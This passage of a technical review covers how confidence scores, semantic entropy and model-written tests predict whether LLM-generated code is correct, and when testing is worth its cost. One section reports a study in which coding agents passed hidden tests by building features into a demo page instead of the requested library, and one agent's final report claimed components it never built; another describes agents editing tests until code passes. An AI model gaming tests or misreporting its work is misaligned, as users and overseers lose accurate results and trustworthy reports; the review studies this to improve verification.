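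On LiveCodeBench, DSDE predicted whether the returned program was correct with an AUROC of 0.844 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, 0.808 for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 0.825 for Claude Opus 4.5. These values are much higher than the 0.60 to 0.70 that Rathnasuriya and Yang reported for the best scores on their models, although the benchmarks also differ.

Most of the improvement probably comes from running the code rather than from measuring the degree of difference. A score that appears to be plain entropy over the same groups had an AUROC of 0.824 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.826 for SDE and 0.844 for DSDE. The paper reports only 0.534 for the incoherence score of Valentin and colleagues. The formulas can hardly explain such a gap, because SDE is exactly half the incoherence on a random input if no program crashes. The gap seems more likely to come from differences in how the researchers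 computed the two scores, such as the number of inputs or the treatment of crashes.

The headline AUROCs are also somewhat flattering, for two reasons:

- **Mixed difficulty.** A score can do well on a mixed set partly by recognising hard problems. On medium problems alone, DSDE's AUROC was 0.752 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.733 for Claude Opus 4.5.
- **Borrowed inputs.** The researchers made their inputs by altering the benchmark's own test inputs, which a pipeline in real use may not have. Without them, the AUROC for GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.844 to 0.787.

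Many BigCodeBench tasks accept a range of outputs, so exact matching would have put valid programs in different groups. The researchers instead grouped programs by whether their outputs met conditions in the task description, which gave an AUROC of 0.668.

Ren, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Code-MUE*, use a different formula that also counts partial agreement. They fill an n-by-n table W with the share of inputs on which each pair of programs behaves the same, divide it by n, and compute the eigenvalues λₖ of the result. The uncertainty score is

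U = −(Σ λₖ ln λₖ) / ln n.

If the groups in the example never agree on any input, the nonzero eigenvalues are the group shares, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The sum is again 0.90, and dividing by ln 10 gives a score of 0.39. If the groups agreed on 90% of the inputs, the sum would fall to 0.24 and the score to 0.10.

The researchers sampled 100 programs per task from eight models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, and ran them on up to 20 inputs. By default, half the inputs were edge cases such as zero and the empty list, and a model wrote the rest. On HumanEval, the rank correlation between uncertainty and Pass@1 reached −0.987 for GPT-4.1-mini. Part of this correlation probably follows from how uncertainty is measured. If 95 of 100 programs are correct, at least 95 must behave alike, so the uncertainty has to be low.

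Unlike the AUROC figures above, those in *Code-MUE* measure how well a score predicts whether at least one of the 100 programs passes. They ranged from 0.638 to 0.919 on HumanEval, from 0.787 to 0.900 on MBPP, and from 0.657 to 0.906 on CodeNet, where the task is to translate programs between languages. The MBPP and CodeNet ranges both extend below 0.85, although the paper's text states that the figures stayed above it on those two datasets.

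### Using agreement to abstain

Ravuri used the largest group's share to decide whether to return a program. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku each wrote 50 programs for each of 219 LiveCodeBench tasks. A random program was right 34% of the time, compared with 49% for a program from the largest group. When the threshold for the share was high enough to exclude every wrong answer, the system answered 33 tasks, or 15%. The thesis's more prominent figure of 15.6% leaves out seven tasks that accept several different outputs.

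The zero error rate is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Ravuri chose the threshold on the same tasks and only 33 answers were counted. A system that was wrong 9% of the time would still get all 33 right about 4% of the time.

A looser threshold gave right answers on 31% of the tasks with an error rate of 2%. That rate seems to be a share of all tasks, not of the answers returned, because the thesis defines it that way elsewhere and the figures for a 1% limit make sense only on that reading. If so, about four of 72 returned answers were wrong, or nearly 6%.

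Sharma and David set an abstention threshold for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, counting a program as correct if it passed more than 90% of its tests. They first removed some of the wrong programs at random, because there were so many that rejecting everything would have looked accurate. Their entropy score then made the right decision 81.2% of the time, against 36.5% for the model's own probabilities. It wrongly rejected 17.5% of programs and, they report, wrongly accepted only 0.01%. The outcomes add up to 100% only if that last figure is about 1.3%, so they may have printed the fraction 0.01 as a percentage.

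### When every program has the same mistake

The main objection to all these scores is that they measure consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. Sampling more programs doesn't fix this. If a model misreads a task 95% of the time, the largest group's share settles at around 0.95 as samples are added, which gives the wrong answer a high confidence score.

In one example from *Code-MUE*, a HumanEval task asks for the even digits between two integers, so the output can contain only single digits. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B consistently wrote programs that return even integers, including 10 and 12. None of its programs passed, but the uncertainty score was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model's training data contained many more programs that find even integers than even digits.

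Unclear task descriptions cause some of these errors. In Ravuri's HumanEval experiment with GPT-4o, four wrong programs had confidence scores above the threshold. One task was to sort integers by the sum of their digits, but its description didn't specify how to treat the minus sign of a negative number. After Ravuri clarified the four descriptions, the model produced correct programs with high confidence for all of them. A pipeline can't clarify descriptions like these by itself, because someone has to know the intended behavior.

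The problem may be worse for stronger models. Ravuri also set a threshold for each model so that it gave as many right answers as a randomly chosen program would, and counted the remaining wrong answers. For GPT-4o, wrong answers fell from 63% of tasks to 4%. For the stronger GPT-4.1, they fell only from 34% to 10%, so more than a quarter of its errors got through. Some of this difference is expected, because a system that has to answer more tasks needs a lower threshold.

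Wei and colleagues measured how often a model repeats a mistake. They sampled six programs from one model for each easy LiveCodeBench problem and looked at the problems on which at least three were wrong. At least five of the six programs had the same wrong behaviour on 31% of these problems for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. When three programs came from each model, the figure was 6%, so the two models sometimes made the same mistake, but much less often than either repeated its own.

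This suggests sampling from different models. Wei and colleagues average the models' group shares and compute the entropy of the average, which they call ensemble semantic entropy. For L models, it splits into two parts:

H(average) = (1/L) Σ H(model) + D,

where H is semantic entropy and D, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the models disagree with each other. Suppose all of one model's programs behave one way and all of another's behave a second way. Each model's own entropy is 0, but the entropy of the average is ln 2, or 0.69, and all of it comes from D.

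The researchers tested this on LiveCodeBench with 12 programs per problem, either all from one model or six from each of two. The system returned a program from the largest group when the entropy was low enough and abstained otherwise. The table shows how many of the right answers it accepted at thresholds where it also accepted 5% or 10% of the wrong ones.

| Model and partner | Right answers accepted at 5%: alone | With partner | Right answers accepted at 10%: alone | With partner |
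|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, with GLM4-9B | 39.6% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, with Qwen3-8B | 18.0% | 48.9% | 36.0% | 77.4% |
| gpt-oss-20B, with Qwen3-Coder-30B | 40.5% | 60.4% | 80.8% | 87.5% |

When Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20B are each used alone, the share accepted at 10% is almost exactly twice the share at 5%. This would happen if more than 10% of the wrong answers had an entropy of zero, meaning that all 12 programs agreed. No threshold could then separate those answers from right ones with the same score, and the single-model figures would be interpolations that a real gate could reach only by accepting some answers at random.

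The paper's abstract reports a 53.4% improvement in accuracy. This is the relative gain in the best of the three settings, where the share of correct decisions to accept or abstain rose from 40.9% to 62.6%.

Adding a partner also changes which programs the system is judging, so some of the gain may not come from disagreement between models. The correlation between entropy and correctness was −0.674 for Qwen3-8B alone and −0.740 when it was paired with GLM4-9B, but GLM4-9B alone already had −0.737. The pair of gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-Coder-30B is better evidence that disagreement helps, because its correlation of −0.712 was stronger than either model's alone (−0.596 and −0.668). Pairing gpt-oss-120B with gpt-oss-20B brought no improvement. Pairs from different model families gained more than pairs from the same family, as one would expect if related models share more of their mistakes.

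### What the scores cost

Unlike token probabilities, these scores require writing several more programs and running all of them. Valentin and colleagues measured how the number of programs affected error detection for GPT-4o. The costs cover writing the programs for all 426 MBPP tasks.

| Programs per task | Tasks with errors detected, MBPP | Tasks with errors detected, HumanEval | Cost for MBPP |
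|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 33% | $1.76 |
| 5 | 64% | 58% | $4.40 |
| 10 | 72% | 70% | $8.81 |
| 50 | 81% | 82% | $43.95 |

Extra inputs take less compute but improve detection less. Increasing the inputs from 100 to 10,000 raised detection on MBPP from 68% to 74%. Raising the temperature, which makes the programs more varied, helped more and took almost no extra compute. Detection rose from 54% at a temperature of 0.2 to 81% at 1.

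In *Code-MUE*, with 100 programs and 20 inputs, writing the programs took 93% of the total time and running them took less than 1%. Using 25 programs instead of 100 cut the total time by about 60% and lowered the AUROC only from 0.782 to 0.765. With five programs, the AUROC was 0.635.

The method from He and colleagues took about 5.7 seconds per LiveCodeBench task with ten programs from GPT-4o-mini and ten inputs, and roughly half of that time was spent writing the programs. The incoherence method took about 27 seconds with 1,000 inputs. With only three programs and three inputs, the method from He and colleagues took about 2 seconds and still gave an AUROC of 0.783.

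Computing an agreement score can easily take more computation than the test it is supposed to save. Comparing ten programs on ten inputs requires generating nine extra programs and doing 100 runs. The reduced HumanEval+ suite has about 16 tests per exercise, so testing the original program would take about 16 runs and no extra programs, and would give a more reliable answer. For short functions with trusted tests, there is little reason to use agreement to decide whether to test.

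The scores make more sense when no trusted tests exist, or when checking the code takes a lot of time or effort, as with a slow test suite or a developer's review. They also require less extra computation in a pipeline that already generates several programs to choose the best one, because the only added steps are producing inputs and running the programs on them.

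## How far can tests written by a model be trusted?

To write a test, a model reads the task description, and sometimes the program, then chooses an input and predicts the expected output, which is what a correct program would return. The expected output may be wrong, so that correct programs fail the test, or the test may be too weak, so that incorrect programs can still pass.

*Toward Automated Validation of Language Model Synthesized Test Cases using Semantic Entropy* (Taherkhani, Shin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a test with a wrong expected output. GPT-4o wrote the test for a function that takes the heights of a row of vertical lines and returns the most water that any two of them could hold. For the heights 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 1, it gave 8 as the expected output. The right answer is 20, from the lines of height 4 and 9, which are five places apart. A correct program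 fails this test, and a pipeline that relies on the test would try to repair the program.

Models seem to be better at choosing test inputs than at predicting the correct outputs. *Nexus* (2025) sorted the incorrect tests that GPT-4.1-nano wrote for seven benchmarks. On six of them, 80–91% of these tests had a wrong expected output rather than a bad input, and on the seventh none had a bad input. *From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return* (2026) examined 19 sets of tests that a gpt-oss model wrote and the benchmark's reference solution failed. Of the 69 expected outputs it could check, 20 differed from the reference. One test expected 15 where the answer was 8. Another expected exactly 0.000001 as the decimal part of 123.000001, although rounding in computer arithmetic gives a slightly different number.

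Tests written by models also often miss bugs. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen2.5 models to generate 50 tests per competition problem, then ran the valid ones on wrong solutions that people had submitted. The tests often caught fewer than 60% of these solutions, and they caught every known wrong solution on fewer than 10% of problems. Solutions written by models passed the generated tests easily.

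The usual checks on test quality don't reveal whether a test expects the wrong output. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026), 72.1% of 14,320 generated unit tests compiled, ran and contained more than a placeholder. But a test can run every line of a program before its assertion fails, so coverage (the share of the code that the tests run) doesn't show whether the expected output is right. Worse, a test that expects a faulty program's output will pass on that program and cover its code, so a filter based on passing and coverage will favour it, as *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out.

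The title of *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) suggests that human review may not be a strong safeguard either. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that models wrote better, but still unreliable, tests when given a written description of the intended behaviour.

### What a pass or a failure is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far a test result should change the estimate that a program is right. Let q be the probability before the test, a the share of right programs that pass, and b the share of wrong programs that pass. Then

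P(right, after a pass) = qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

P(right, after a failure) = q(1 − a) / (q(1 − a) + (1 − q)(1 − b)).

Suppose that 70 of 100 programs are correct, and that a generated test passes 90% of correct programs and 40% of incorrect ones. The test passes 63 correct programs and 12 incorrect ones, so a pass raises the probability that a program is correct from 0.70 to 63/75, or 0.84. It fails 7 correct programs and 18 incorrect ones, so a failure lowers that probability to 7/25, or 0.28.

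With a trusted test, a would be 1 and a failure would settle the matter. With a generated test, the meaning of a failure depends on the confidence score, which supplies q if it is calibrated:

| Probability before the test | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.76 |

A program with an initial confidence score of 0.95 is still probably correct after failing a model-written test, and the error is more likely to be in the test. At this confidence level, a pipeline that rewrites every failing program would do more harm than good unless its rewrites are correct more than 76% of the time.

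Running more tests helps only if they make different mistakes. Five passes on independent tests of this kind would raise the probability that the code is correct from 0.70 to 0.99. If all five tests are based on the same misreading and always give the same result, the first pass raises the probability to 0.84 and the other four add nothing.

Weak tests overlap in the same way. In *Rethinking Verification*, the share of wrong programs detected levels off at roughly

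1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ)

as tests are added, where p is the average chance that one test exposes the error and ρ is the average correlation between tests. If both are 0.2, the ceiling is 67%, whereas 50 independent tests would catch nearly everything. The researchers derived this for tests whose expected outputs came from a correct solution, so the ceiling applies even when every expected output is true.

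### When the program and the test share a mistake

A model that misreads a task may repeat the misreading in both the program and the test, so the wrong program passes. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this effect with Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. They had each model write ten programs for each task in HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench. For each task, they kept the wrong program that failed the fewest of the benchmark's tests, excluding any that failed more than half.

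Model-written tests caught about 25% of the wrong programs when they were written from the task description alone, in a fresh session. Tests written later in the same conversation as the program, as in an ordinary coding session, caught about 14%. A wrong program counted as caught only if a test failed on it and passed on the reference solution.

Showing the program to a model in a fresh session had a similar effect. Adding the program to the description lowered detection by 9 (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 18 (GPT-4.1-mini) percentage points. Then removing the description lowered detection by only another 1.9 points on average, so the models seem to have relied mostly on the code once they could see it. Asking them to reason step by step or to check their own tests didn't remove the problem. On MBPP, even deliberately vague descriptions without the code led to better tests than the full description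 with it.

Tests written from the description alone seem to catch more errors because their expected outputs are better, although Konstantinou and colleagues did not grade those outputs directly. The number of tests doesn't explain the difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it saw the code and checked its own work, against 4,374 from the description alone, and the larger set caught fewer errors. Coverage doesn't explain it either, because tests written from the description often triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently than the others did, yet caught it more often.

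At these detection rates, a pass is very little evidence that a program is correct. Even if every correct program passes, a pass raises the probability that a program is correct from 0.70 to only 0.76 with a detection rate of 25%, and to 0.73 with a rate of 14%. Ordinary bugs should be easier to catch, since the researchers picked hard ones. The experiment used only incorrect programs, so it didn't measure how often the tests would reject correct ones.

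A model can also write weak tests for a task it fully understands, because it tests only the cases it thought of. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) planted 46 faults in three small services that remember earlier requests. The original programs were correct, but the tests that came with them missed faults involving subtle interactions. A verifier that worked from the specification in a fresh context caught more of the faults, but a few of its expected outputs were wrong. Using a verifier from another provider did not improve detection.

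That last result can be reconciled with the finding of Wei and colleagues that models from different families share fewer mistakes. In this study the builder had not misread the specification, so there was no shared misreading for a different model to avoid. A second provider may still help on tasks that the first model gets wrong.

### Writing the test separately and freezing it

A coding agent can hide its own mistakes in a further way, by changing a test until its code passes. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *EXECCRITIC*, built a system that gives testing and repair to two separate agents. It works as follows:

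1. The test agent reads the bug report and the faulty project, and writes a test without seeing any attempted repair.
2. A control program runs the test on the faulty project. The test must run properly and fail, and the agent gets up to five tries.
3. The control program freezes the first test that qualifies.
4. The repair agent changes the source code, sees the test's output, and can revise its change up to five times. It can't edit the test.
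5. A pass ends the process. The agent may also submit a change that fails, if it thinks the test is wrong.

If no test qualifies, the system submits the first repair. The benchmark's hidden tests make the final judgment in every case.

One bug in Django, a Python web framework, shows how this can help. The code was supposed to reject an argument of the wrong type. The agent's first repair checked the type only if the argument counted as true in Python. An empty list counts as false, so the code still accepted it. The frozen test failed, and the agent changed the condition to cover every value except None. An agent that had overlooked the empty list would probably have left it out of its own test too.

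Step 2 doesn't show whether a test is right, because a test with the wrong expected output will usually fail on the faulty project too. The researchers counted a test as valid if it failed on the faulty project and passed after the official repair. The agents never saw this result. The table shows the share of valid tests from each source and the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved with them. Both repair agents use Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, and the solved shares are averages of three runs.

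| Source of the tests | Valid tests | Solved, original repair agent | Solved, trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | – | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Original Qwen | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained Qwen | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| The benchmark's own tests | – | 69.4% | 77.6% |

With the same repair agent, Qwen's own tests reduced performance by 3.9 points, while GPT-5.6's tests improved it by 4.1. Because only the tests changed, this is strong evidence that generated tests can do harm. It also suggests that a pipeline should not act on its tests when their validity is below some threshold. For these agents, the threshold is between 22% and 62%, but three sources of tests are too few to locate it more precisely.

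The researchers trained the test agent on 5,000 examples from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which raised the share of valid tests from 22.2% to 39.6%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 62.2%. The agent received no reward for an invalid test, and the highest reward for a valid test that accepted every correct repair in a sample and rejected every wrong one. The agent was trained only on Python. It did about as well on Rust (66.7%) and C++ (58.3%), but much worse on C (26.1%) and Java (2.4%).

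The complete trained system solved 72.6% of tasks, 11.4 points more than the original repair agent without tests. Training the repair agent added 7.1 of those points without any tests, and the tests added the other 4.3. However, the full system uses more computation because it also writes tests and revises code. The paper doesn't report how well the repair agent would do if it used the same amount of computation another way, such as writing several repairs and choosing one.

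GPT-5.6 also gained from tests it had written in a separate session, improving from 81.5% to 85.7% on SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-Bench Pro it gained only 0.7 points, from 61.6% to 62.3%, although the benchmark's own tests raised the figure to 73.4%. Tao and colleagues suggest that a test focused on one behaviour covers too little of a Pro task, which has 14 relevant hidden tests on average, compared with 3 for Verified. Pro's faulty tasks may also contribute, since an agent can learn of a requirement missing from the task description from the benchmark's tests, but not from a test written from that description.

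Separation doesn't make the two agents' errors independent, because both read the same bug report and can misread it in the same way.

### When a pass stops the search for errors

Even without a false expected output, a passing test can do harm if it checks something irrelevant and the model takes the pass as reassurance. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration, Not Compilation*, studied this in probabilistic programs, which fit statistical models to data. Such a program can run without errors and still be wrong, for example by assuming a bell curve for data with many extreme values. The study's "unit tests" checked only that a program ran and returned finite numbers in the right shape, and all the wrong programs passed them.

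The researchers gave 15 models programs with statistical errors that nobody could spot from the code alone, and up to three rounds to repair them. The models repaired 27% of the programs when told that all checks had passed, 36% when given no test result, and 46% when told how the program's predictions differed from the data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired 25%, 75% and 100% under the same three conditions.

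By Bayes' rule, a test that every program passes should not change anyone's estimate of whether a program is correct, but the models apparently treated a pass as evidence of correctness. Part of the difference may come from the wording of the prompt without a test result, which included a hint that the program might be wrong and a request for a corrected version. Every starting program was also wrong, so the experiment measures the harm of leaving wrong programs unchanged but not the benefit of leaving correct ones unchanged.

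In the paper's results, Gemini-2.5-pro repaired 75% of the programs with unit-test feedback and 58% without it, and Gemini-2.5-flash repaired 67% with it and 58% without. These results contradict the paper's claim that unit-test feedback was never better than no feedback.

Unit tests also miss errors that models make on their own. When nine models wrote probabilistic programs from scratch, 15% to 47% of the programs that ran were statistically wrong, depending on the model, and the unit tests flagged none of them.

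### Passing the tests without doing the job

Even accurate and thorough tests can mislead if they don't measure what the user asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave two coding agents a working data table written with React, a toolkit for web pages, and asked for a reusable library that did the same in Angular, a rival toolkit. The agents were GitHub's Copilot CLI running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The result was compared with the original using 222 trusted tests, whose code the agents could not see. The original passed all of them.

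The tests had to run on a demonstration page, because a component library does nothing until a page uses it. So an agent could pass the tests by putting the behaviour in the demonstration page and leaving it out of the library.

In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests and delivered real but incomplete libraries, which passed 148 to 189 of the tests. In the other twelve, the agents could run the tests as they worked and see which ones failed. Eleven of those runs passed 221 or 222 tests. But in seven of the eleven, at least one of four main functions, such as sorting or selecting rows, was missing from the library or present in code that the page never used.

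To confirm this, the researchers disabled parts of the libraries. When they disabled column resizing in one of GPT-5.5's libraries, all 29 resizing tests still passed. The same change to one of Claude's libraries caused 12 of the 29 to fail. Another GPT-5.5 run put everything in a single 1,758-line file with no library, yet its closing report listed the components it had supposedly built.

Claude did this in two of its six runs with tests, and GPT-5.5 did in five of six. A prompt that described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal" may have helped Claude, which had no such failures with that prompt, but GPT-5.5 still failed in two of three runs. Claude also included no unit tests of its own in any of the six runs with access to the tests, but included 10 or 11 in each of the three runs without access.

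*Building to the Test* covers only eighteen runs on one task, so it can't show how common this failure is, and it leaves that question open. It does show that a high test score can hide the failure completely. A confidence score fitted to such test results would predict whether the demonstration page works, and would be wrong about the library.

### Scoring the tests

Methods that estimate whether a program is right can also be applied to tests. VALTEST, which Taherkhani and colleagues introduced in 2024, predicts whether a test is valid from the model's uncertainty while writing it. It computes the entropy of each token in the input and the expected output, summarises each part with five statistics such as the mean and the maximum, and feeds the ten numbers to a trained classifier. It needs no extra calls to the model, but the training labels come from running tests on known correct solutions.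 The researchers call their measure semantic entropy because it covers only the tokens that carry the test's meaning, but unlike the semantic entropy in the previous section, it does not group programs by behaviour.

In the water example, the false expected output of 8 had an entropy of 1.3, and another false output had an entropy of 2. The outputs of the two valid tests had entropies of 0.1 and 0. Across the experiments, uncertainty about the output predicted invalid tests much better than uncertainty about the input did.

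Among tests written by GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the filter raised the share that were valid by 8 to 29 points, depending on the model and benchmark. On LeetCode problems, the average rose from 62% to 87%. The remaining tests were somewhat weaker, because the filter also threw out useful ones. The mutation score, which is the share of deliberately broken programs that the tests catch, fell by 3 to 7 points on average, and by 17 for Llama on HumanEval.

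This trade can be worthwhile. The earlier test passed 90% of right programs and 40% of wrong ones. If filtering changes these rates to 97% and 45%, a program with a 0.70 probability of being right still rises to about 0.83 after a pass, but falls to 0.11 after a failure instead of 0.28, which makes failures much safer to act on. In a repair loop where GPT-4o wrote the tests and o3-mini wrote the code, filtering raised Pass@1 on BigCodeBench from 56% to 67%, and on its hardest tasks from 30% to 37%.

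VALTEST misses many errors that the model makes confidently. It caught 66% of the 522 invalid tests that GPT-4o wrote for HumanEval, and did slightly worse, at 62%, on those linked to unclear task descriptions. For example, one test for a function that counts the vowels in a word expected 0 for an empty string. The researchers labelled it invalid because the reference solution crashes on an empty string. Most programmers would probably consider the test correct, but "valid" here means that a test agrees with one particular solution.

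Silva and Perera (2026), in *BACE*, keep doubtful tests but give them less weight. If a test is valid with probability t, then

P(pass, if the program is right) = t + α(1 − t)

P(pass, if the program is wrong) = βt + γ(1 − t),

where α is the chance that a right program passes an invalid test, β the chance that a wrong program passes a valid one, and γ the chance that a wrong program passes an invalid one. With t = 0.875, α = 0.2, and β and γ both 0.4, these give the 90% and 40% of the earlier example. As t falls, a failure counts for less against the program.

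The system also revises t, using the programs' results to evaluate the tests. When a program that is likely to be correct passes a test, the test becomes more likely to be valid. If wrong programs are more likely to pass an invalid test than a valid one, a pass by a program that is unlikely to be correct makes the test less likely to be valid. With α = 0.1, β = 0.2 and γ = 0.5, this happens when the program's probability of being correct is below 0.25.

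Without an outside reference, wrong programs and wrong tests could keep confirming each other. The system therefore treats the few worked examples in the task description as nearly certain to be correct, and rejects any program that fails one. With GPT-5-Mini, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and gpt-oss-120B, its solve rate on recent LiveCodeBench problems was 2.5 to 5.4 points higher than that of CodeSIM, which doesn't use generated tests. AgentCoder, which assumes generated tests are correct, did worse with gpt-oss-120B than asking the model directly for a program.

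### Do a model's tests agree with its programs?

A model expresses its idea of a task twice, in the programs it writes and in the tests it writes. Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, call a model code-test calibrated if the two agree in the following sense. For any program c,

P(a new program behaves exactly like c) = P(c passes a new set of tests),

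where the model writes both the new program and the new tests. If 60% of a model's programs behave like c, then 60% of the test sets it writes should accept c.

Unlike ordinary calibration, this equation doesn't include the true answer, so a model that makes the same mistake in all its programs and tests could satisfy it perfectly. But a mismatch shows that at least one of the two is unreliable.

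The researchers looked for a mismatch indirectly. They had three open-weight models, Qwen3-235B, gpt-oss-120B and MiniMax-M2.1, each write ten programs and ten sets of tests per task. If the models were code-test calibrated, choosing the program that passes the most tests should work as well as choosing the one that behaves most like the others. Choosing by tests worked better across three benchmarks. On a set of quantum-computing tasks, it raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-120B from 42% for a random program to as much as 54%, while choosing by similarity reached about 48%. The researchers conclude that frontier models are not code-test calibrated. The result also suggests that the tests provided information for choosing among these programs that agreement between them did not.

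Model-written tests were less dependable as feedback for rewriting code. Qwen3-235B revised its programs over ten rounds, using either the benchmark's tests or its own. With the benchmark's tests, it reached 64% on the hardest BigCodeBench tasks and 72% on both the quantum tasks and LeetCode problems. With its own tests, it scored about 31 points lower on BigCodeBench and 16 points lower on the quantum tasks, but almost the same on LeetCode, where the descriptions include worked examples. gpt-oss-120B and MiniMax-M2.1 barely improved with feedback from their own tests.

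The paper's theory explains the gap by the ambiguity of the task. Over T rounds, the average shortfall from the best possible solution is at most

β√(Γ/T) + Δ,

where β is a constant unrelated to the one in *BACE*, Γ measures the uncertainty that running code can remove, and Δ is the loss from not knowing what the user meant. The first term shrinks as the model runs more code, provided Γ stays bounded, but Δ does not. In this account, no number of generated tests can replace a missing requirement.

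Ambiguous descriptions can't explain all of the gap between apparent and real success. Every model received the same descriptions, yet Menet and colleagues found larger gaps for gpt-oss-120B and MiniMax-M2.1 than for Qwen3-235B, so some of the gap must come from how well each model writes tests. Better descriptions did help. After Gemini 3 Pro added examples to the quantum tasks, Qwen3-235B's improvement over ten rounds rose from 3.2 to 7.1 points, although the examples came from the benchmark's hidden tests and so revealed part of the answer.

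The researchers also estimate Δ without trusted tests, from how often two of the model's late revisions behave differently. The estimates were 27% on BigCodeBench and 12% on the quantum tasks, compared with measured gaps of 31% and 16%. A pipeline could use such an estimate to decide when to stop testing and ask the user a question, but the estimate would not reveal a misreading shared by all the revisions.

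## When is running a test worth what it costs?

A test is worth running if it saves more, on average, than it costs. The saving depends on what would happen to the program without the test. Some systems would use an untested program and others would discard it, and these two cases lead to opposite rules about which programs to test.

### Two rules for a perfect test

Suppose the test is perfect, so every correct program passes and every incorrect one fails. Let p be the probability that a program is correct and c the cost of testing it.

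Some systems ship a program unless a test stops it. If an error costs L, shipping an untested program loses (1 − p)L on average. Testing the program costs c and prevents that loss, so the system should test when

(1 − p)L > c, which means p < 1 − c/L.

This ship-by-default rule selects the doubtful programs for testing. If a failed program still has to be rewritten at a cost of K, the test saves only L − K, which should replace L.

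Other systems accept only verified code. An untested program then earns nothing, and a tested one earns R if it is correct, so a test brings in pR − c on average. The system should test when

pR > c, which means p > c/R.

This verified-only rule selects the promising programs, because a test on a program that will almost certainly fail is a waste. With L and R both set to 100, the rules give these thresholds:

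| Cost of the test | Ship by default: test if | Verified only: test if |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | p < 0.95 | p > 0.05 |
| 50 | p < 0.50 | p > 0.50 |
| 90 | p < 0.10 | p > 0.90 |

When tests cost little, the two rules for deciding whether to test give different results only for programs that are almost certainly right or almost certainly wrong. No program qualifies for testing under both rules when a test costs 90.

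The ship-by-default rule fits a code-completion tool, or an assistant whose users paste its answers straight into their scripts, because people will run that code whether or not anyone tests it. The verified-only rule fits a project that merges no change until its full test suite passes, or a programming contest that gives points only for accepted solutions. A gate designed for one setting could test exactly the wrong programs in the other. Both rules need p to be a calibrated probability, not just a ranking.

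A system that can ship, discard or test a program needs both rules at once. Compared with knowing for free whether the program is right, shipping it loses (1 − p)L on average, discarding it loses pR, and testing it loses c. The system should choose the smallest of the three, which means testing when

c/R < p < 1 − c/L.

With L = R = 100 and c = 5, that range runs from 0.05 to 0.95. It shrinks as tests become more expensive and disappears at c = 50. If a test costs 90, the system should never test and just ship the programs that are more likely right than wrong.

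*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani et al., 2026) proves that when the score is calibrated, the best policy uses one threshold for discarding code and another for shipping it. The paper also shows that this policy saves little unless many scores are close to 0 or 1.

The experiments used Sudoku and maths problems, not code. Using only a score that takes little compute, the system solved 33.6% of the Sudoku puzzles. Adding a more compute-intensive check on every step raised this to 44.2%, with 5.32 checks per puzzle, while checking selectively reached 43.1% with 2.87. On the hardest maths problems, where the scores were less decisive, selective checking solved 60% with 2 checks per problem, and checking every step solved 63.5% with 2.8. The system also checks a small random share of its high-confidence answers, because errors among them would otherwise go undetected.

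### When the test makes mistakes

A test result is useful only if it can change what the system does next. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) credits this principle to Ronald Howard's 1966 work on the value of information. The generated test from earlier passes 90% of correct programs and 40% of incorrect ones. Suppose the system runs it on 100 programs, 70 of which are correct. If the system ships all 100 whatever the results, it ships the same 30 incorrect programs it would have shipped without the test, and testing has only added to the cost.

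A system that does act on the results will also reject some correct programs. Let a be the share of correct programs that pass, b the share of incorrect programs that pass, and F the loss from rejecting a correct program. A system that ships by default should then test when

(1 − p)(1 − b)L > c + p(1 − a)F.

The left side is the average loss from the errors that the test catches. The right side is the cost of the test plus the average loss from false alarms. In a verified-only system, a wrong program that passes also does damage, so the system should test when

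paR − (1 − p)bL > c.

With L, R and F all at 100 and c at 5, the generated test is worth running only for programs with p between 0.35 and 0.79, compared with 0.05 to 0.95 for a test that makes no errors. For a program with p = 0.70, testing reduces the average loss from 30 to 24. For one with p = 0.95, it raises the loss from 5 to 16.5, mostly because of false alarms. Above p = 0.86, the test would be useless even if c were 0, because a program that failed it would still be more likely right than wrong. If c were above 25, the test wouldn't be worth running for any program.

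The size of the possible loss matters as much as p. Wang and colleagues study AI agents that act on stored memories, such as a delivery address saved sixty days ago. An agent can reasonably send printed documents to that address without checking it, but should confirm it before sending something valuable. Wang and colleagues prove that as the possible loss grows, the best choice can change from acting to checking, and then to declining without a check.

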